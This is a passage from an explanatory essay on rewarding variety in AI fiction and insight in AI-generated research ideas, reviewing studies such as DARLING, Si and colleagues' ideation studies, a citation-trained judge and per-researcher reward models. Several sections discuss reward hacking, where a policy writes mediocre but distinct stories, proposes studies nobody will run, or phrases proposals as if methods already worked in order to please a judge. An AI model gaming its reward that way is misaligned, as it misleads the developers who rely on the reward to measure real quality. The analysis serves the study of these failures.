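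The probabilities may matter little, since a plain request for a list of jokes scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found the method no better than asking for many answers at once. Either way, trained models can evidently still produce more variety than they usually do. Schaeffer and colleagues got a similar result by telling models to write as a poet known for startling images. Among the metaphors that an AI labeller could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

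### Training for variety

Developers can also build variety into training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Chung and colleagues (2025) that trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A pair counts for more when the preferred answer is unlike the other answers to its prompt. If the burglar ending has four times the weight of the sale ending, one rater's vote for the burglar has as much influence as four votes for the sale. The method is fairly safe because it promotes only unusual answers that somebody preferred, but raters with a strong typicality bias would prefer few such answers.

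*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds measures of novelty and surprise to the same kind of training. Its dataset contains more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 creativity tests. Based on automatic measures and human evaluations, the paper reports that the method is promising for making two small models more creative while maintaining quality. Many creativity tests in psychology require answers much shorter than a story, so success on them may not carry over to fiction.

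The DARLING method, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), changes the reward itself by multiplying each answer's quality by its distinctness within the sampled group. In a simple version, distinctness is the share of the other answers that express a different idea. Suppose the policy writes three piano stories about the grandmother and one about a burglar:

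| Story | Quality | Distinctness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother (three versions) | 8 | 1/3 | 2.7 |
| Burglar | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |

If the reward is quality alone, the group's average is 7.5, and training discourages the burglar story. With the combined reward, the average is 3.5, and training encourages only the burglar story. Because the combined reward is a product, nonsense still earns nothing, as in Kim and Runco's formula. But a burglar story with a quality of only 3 would also earn more than each of the three good stories about the grandmother, so the policy can gain by writing mediocre stories that are different.

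DARLING's published results show no such loss. Its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models scored higher on both quality and variety than models trained with ordinary GRPO, even when the researchers changed how randomly the models chose words. The researchers measured variety by differences in meaning and by the share of four-word sequences that were unique. They measured quality by win rates on two general chatbot benchmarks with AI judges, which are weak evidence about fiction.

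CreativeInstruct, the method that helped with mathematics, teaches a model to mark passages where it should write more freely, as its base model would. Annotators rated its stories more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

None of the gains described here comes from a panel identified as expert writers. Experts could check these results, and they could also judge variety directly if developers showed them sets of stories. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes training models on comparisons between groups of answers, and reports better fiction than from training on single answers. A novelist comparing two sets of five piano stories would quickly notice if every story in a set had a grandmother, and could decide whether a weaker but more varied set was preferable. Each comparison would require reading ten stories instead of two, so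 developers would probably use this method to supplement ordinary rankings.

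## Rewarding insight in research ideas and arguments

A research idea makes a prediction, for example that a method will work or that an experiment will reveal something. An idea that experts find new and exciting on paper can fail when tested. Testing therefore gives developers a check on expert rankings that fiction doesn't offer, since no later event can show that a novelist was wrong to prefer one story to another. But the check can take months of work for each idea, so reward models for research ideas tend to rely on first impressions or on signs of success that are easier to measure.

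### Judging ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from researchers with ideas from an AI system. Each of 49 researchers in natural language processing received $300 for one idea about a new way of prompting language models, on a topic such as bias, safety or mathematics. The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read related papers, wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates to leave about 200, and ranked those by pairwise comparison.

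A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, so that reviewers would judge the content and not the prose. In a small test, experts could no longer tell the AI ideas from the human ones. The 79 reviewers were mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, each with at least two papers. They wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| | Researchers' ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the AI | AI ideas, chosen by a researcher |
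|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher on novelty than the researchers' ideas in all three statistical tests. The researchers probably hadn't contributed their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

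Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A reward model trained on the overall scores would therefore learn what excites reviewers but almost nothing about which ideas are feasible.

The reviewers also agreed very little. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked those picks against the other half's scores. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50% (a kappa of about 0.12). On the same measure, agreement at two machine-learning conferences was higher, at 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Conference reviewers can see experimental results, which probably makes agreement easier. Small panels may also have lowered agreement in this study,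 since each half had only one or two reviewers.

Five AI judges did no better, matching the reviewers' average scores 43.3% to 53.3% of the time. All five figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the test used only 60 ideas. If so, the sample was too small to show that any of the judges differed from chance or from the human reviewers.

The best of the five, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done much better on an earlier test. When the researchers rewrote ICLR submissions as proposals, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. The two tests aren't identical, but the earlier score may have been higher because a proposal written from a finished paper can contain traces of what turned out to work, which a fresh idea can't. AI reviewers may also look for the wrong things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence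 that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and cover novelty less than expert reviews do.

### The same ideas after months of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones within each researcher's preferred topics, without revealing each idea's source. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

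| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

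Some of the fall could be luck as well. The 24 AI ideas first averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the original study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average when new people judge the same work. This could explain up to about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness scores, leaving about a point unexplained.

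The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. In the first study, reviewers often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Once they had results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. One reviewer had been impressed by an AI idea's plan to collect ratings from native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human studies this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

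All the ideas were about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the drop may be larger or smaller for newer models or other fields. The scores after execution are also still opinions, though better informed.

### The trouble with rewarding first impressions

On most measures, ideas' scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 ideas, but even a weak positive correlation would be a serious problem for a reward model.

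Suppose that first impressions and results both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*. An idea whose first impression is one standard deviation above average then has an expected result *r* standard deviations above average. The best of eight ideas, judged by first impressions, is typically 1.42 standard deviations above average. Choosing it improves the expected result by only 0.14 standard deviations if *r* is 0.1, and worsens it by 0.43 if *r* is −0.3.

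Asking more reviewers could strengthen a weak correlation, but it wouldn't correct a mistake they share, such as giving credit for an ambitious experiment that nobody will run. Policy training would make this worse, because a policy can propose a study with native speakers of twelve languages without having to run it. If the reward model was trained on first impressions, the policy will probably learn to propose such studies.

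Training on the results of carrying out ideas would be safer but very expensive. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. That comes to about $2,900 per idea before computing costs, or nearly $3 million for a thousand ideas. By comparison, three reviews of an idea on paper cost $75. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on past papers whose results are already known.

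### A reward model trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led from Fudan University in China, use citations as the measure of success in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained two models. "Scientific Judge" predicts which of two papers has more citations, and "Scientific Thinker" proposes research ideas that the judge should favour.

The training data came from 2.1 million preprints released up to 2024. The researchers paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and kept a pair if one paper led by at least eight citations and at least 30%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The labels are a by-product of researchers' citations, much as LitBench's labels are of Reddit votes, and no expert compared the papers for the project.

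The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. Training used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows results for the most accurate judge, built on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
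| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Tong and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. This scoring rule makes some of the gains look larger than the improvement in judgement. The smallest model's score rose from 5.3% to 61.9% on the main test, and much of that increase must come from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

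The judge learned something real about citations, since its accuracy held up on papers published after the training period. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, getting only 11 fewer pairs right out of 1,000. The main benefit of training may be that a small, cheap model can judge about as well as a large one, which matters when training a policy takes millions of comparisons.

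The ICLR test is the only one with expert ratings, and it was easy. The researchers took papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's ratings, and the typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the judge can distinguish papers reviewers rated highly from papers they rated poorly, but it is little evidence of how well the judge would rank several decent ideas.

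### Ideas written to please the judge

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up in the same form. It wrote eight proposals for each of 4,000 papers, and a small version of the judge compared them in a round-robin to set their rewards.

To test the result, Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained models each propose an idea for 200 papers from the training period and 200 later ones. Three AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided by majority vote which idea was better:

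| Reward model used to train the 30-billion-parameter policy | Wins against the untrained policy, same period | Wins, later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same judge before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Much of the gain didn't depend on citations. A policy that learned nothing would win about half the time. Using the ordinary Qwen model as the reward accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points above that level on papers from the training period, and 20.5 of the 33 points on later papers. This suggests the policy mostly learned to write proposals that AI models rate highly.

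The evaluation makes this hard to rule out. The three AI models received the same prompt that the reward model received during training, which asked which "paper" would have more citations. They were 84.4% accurate on the citation test, but that test used real papers, whose abstracts describe finished work. The policy writes its proposals as ordinary abstracts, and its reward depends only on the judge's verdicts, so it could gain by writing as if the method already worked.

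The larger Thinker also won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% before training. Those three models judged these comparisons too, so each voted on its own ideas. No person compared the ideas or carried them out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential. The follow-up study gives good reason to take that warning seriously, since AI ideas lost much of their appeal once researchers tried them.

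### What citations measure besides insight

Pairing papers by subfield and date stops the judge from succeeding by favouring popular fields or older papers. Tong and colleagues also tested pairs linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge wasn't relying only on famous authors or fashionable subjects.

But researchers also cite papers for reasons other than insight. A paper may supply a dataset or a tool, survey the field, provide the standard method to beat, or contain a mistake they want to point out. In one published example, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would have more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasons included "citation momentum" and how quickly methods for producing data go out of date. Those are sensible reasons for predicting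 citations, but they have little to do with whether either paper contains a true and surprising idea.

The judge also predicts online attention about as well as it predicts citations. Altmetric measures this attention by counting mentions in news, blogs, policy documents and social media. This result would be expected if the judge had learned which work gets noticed, but it doesn't prove that the judge ignores quality, since good papers can attract both citations and online attention.

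Another problem is that the citation counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when all of those papers had been public for less than two years. Tong and colleagues recognise that some important papers attract few citations at first. A policy trained on early counts will tend to propose the next step in a busy area, because many people already work there and can cite it. That may help a researcher who wants a timely project, but it is a poor way to find ideas that the field isn't ready for.

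### One reward model for each researcher

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each person, whereas citations combine the choices of a whole field. Five AI models each answered the same 400 real requests for research ideas. Two researchers, identified only as "PhD 1" and "PhD 2", rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 without knowing which model had written them. Three AI models also scored the ideas.

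The reward models train on all five ideas for a request at once. Training converts the ratings into target shares, with each share proportional to e^(2 × rating). Ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become shares of about 85%, 12%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The same calculation converts the reward model's scores into shares, and training moves those shares closer to the targets. Ideas with equal ratings get equal target shares, so training also uses the information in ties.

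For each judge, the team trained a model on 320 requests and tested it on the other 80. The table shows how often each model put two ideas in the same order as the researcher, leaving out pairs that the researcher rated equally:

| Whose ratings trained the model | Accuracy on PhD 1's ratings | Accuracy on PhD 2's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
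| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own model was the most accurate, by 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 points for PhD 2. Gu and colleagues don't report the uncertainty of these differences. Similar comparisons between the AI judges' models have a margin of error of about 3 points, and if the same margin applies here, the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance. Gu and colleagues also used the 80 test requests to choose which version of each model to keep, which probably inflated the measured accuracy of each researcher's own model. The evidence for individual taste is therefore fairly good for PhD 2 and weak for PhD 1.

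More notably, each researcher's model predicted the other's ratings well, so most of what the models learned was evidently common to both. Pooling these two researchers' ratings would probably do little harm, and the benefit of twice as many labels might outweigh it. This is a guess, because Gu and colleagues didn't train a pooled model. The two researchers also seem to have worked in the same lab, and people from rival schools of thought could differ much more.

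Replacing the researchers with AI judges would harm the reward model far more. The model trained on Claude Haiku's scores did worse than chance on PhD 2's ratings, although it predicted Gemini's preferences with 91% accuracy. Part of the gap may come from the inputs, because only the models trained on AI scores were also given a literature review. Still, a developer who mixed a few expert ratings with many AI ones would risk training a reward model that predicts the preferences of AI judges instead of experts.

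The two researchers may not count as experts on all these ideas. The requests covered ten areas, from life sciences to law and the humanities, which is too many for two people to know well. On an unfamiliar subject, a researcher can judge whether a plan is clear and sensible but may not know that someone has already done it.

### Training on personal taste

Gu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model against each reward model. They took unusual care to prevent reward hacking. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language so that hype doesn't raise the score. A separate AI judge subtracts up to one point for each of five faults: misrepresenting earlier work or claiming results that don't exist, lack of novelty, impracticality, lack of importance, and incoherence. Answers that are too long or in the wrong format lose further points.

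PhD 1 preferred the ideas from their own policy to those from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 blind comparisons, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30, for a total of 36 out of 60. If each choice were random, a total of 36 or more would occur about 8% of the time. The result is encouraging for such a small model, but GPT-4.1 is more than a year old, and 60 comparisons are too few to be conclusive.

Neither researcher compared their own policy with the one trained for the other. Only the AI judges made that comparison, and each preferred its own policy to either of the other two. So the human results don't show that personalisation helped. A policy trained on pooled ratings might have done just as well.

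In other tests, GPT-5.6 Terra judged the policy trained on its own preferences. It chose the full version over one trained without the five quality checks in 69 of 76 comparisons, and over one trained without the taste reward in 51 of 76. Judging by these choices, the quality checks, which are meant to prevent obvious faults, improved the policy more than the taste reward did.

Terra also compared the trained policy's ideas with the best of eight from the untrained model, as scored by the same reward model. It preferred the trained policy's idea in 60 of 76 comparisons, the same number as against a single unselected idea. Reinforcement learning clearly beat selection here, though only reinforcement learning had the help of the quality checks.

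### Arguments

Experiments usually can't settle an argument in ethics or politics. Experts can check whether its factual premises are true and whether its conclusion follows, but an argument can pass both checks and still contain nothing new to a knowledgeable reader. The reward therefore has to come largely from expert judgement. First impressions are risky here too, because a claim that sounds deep on first reading may prove unsound on the second. AI judges are a doubtful substitute for experts, since added nonsense could sway OpenAI's models in Heilig's experiments.

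Testing a research idea exposes weaknesses that reviewers missed on paper. The nearest equivalent for an argument is a good objection. Developers could ask experts to rank several arguments, show them the strongest objections that other experts can find, and then ask for a new ranking. A reward model trained on the second ranking would be more likely to learn which arguments survive criticism. The pairs whose order changed would be especially useful for testing reward models, because a model that had learned to predict experts' first impressions would get them wrong.

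Experts could also name an earlier source when they mark an argument down as unoriginal. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study did this in 80 of their 298 reviews, linking to existing papers. None of the studies described here tests this two-stage method, but it would take experts hours per set of arguments, compared with the hundred hours it took to try out a single research idea.
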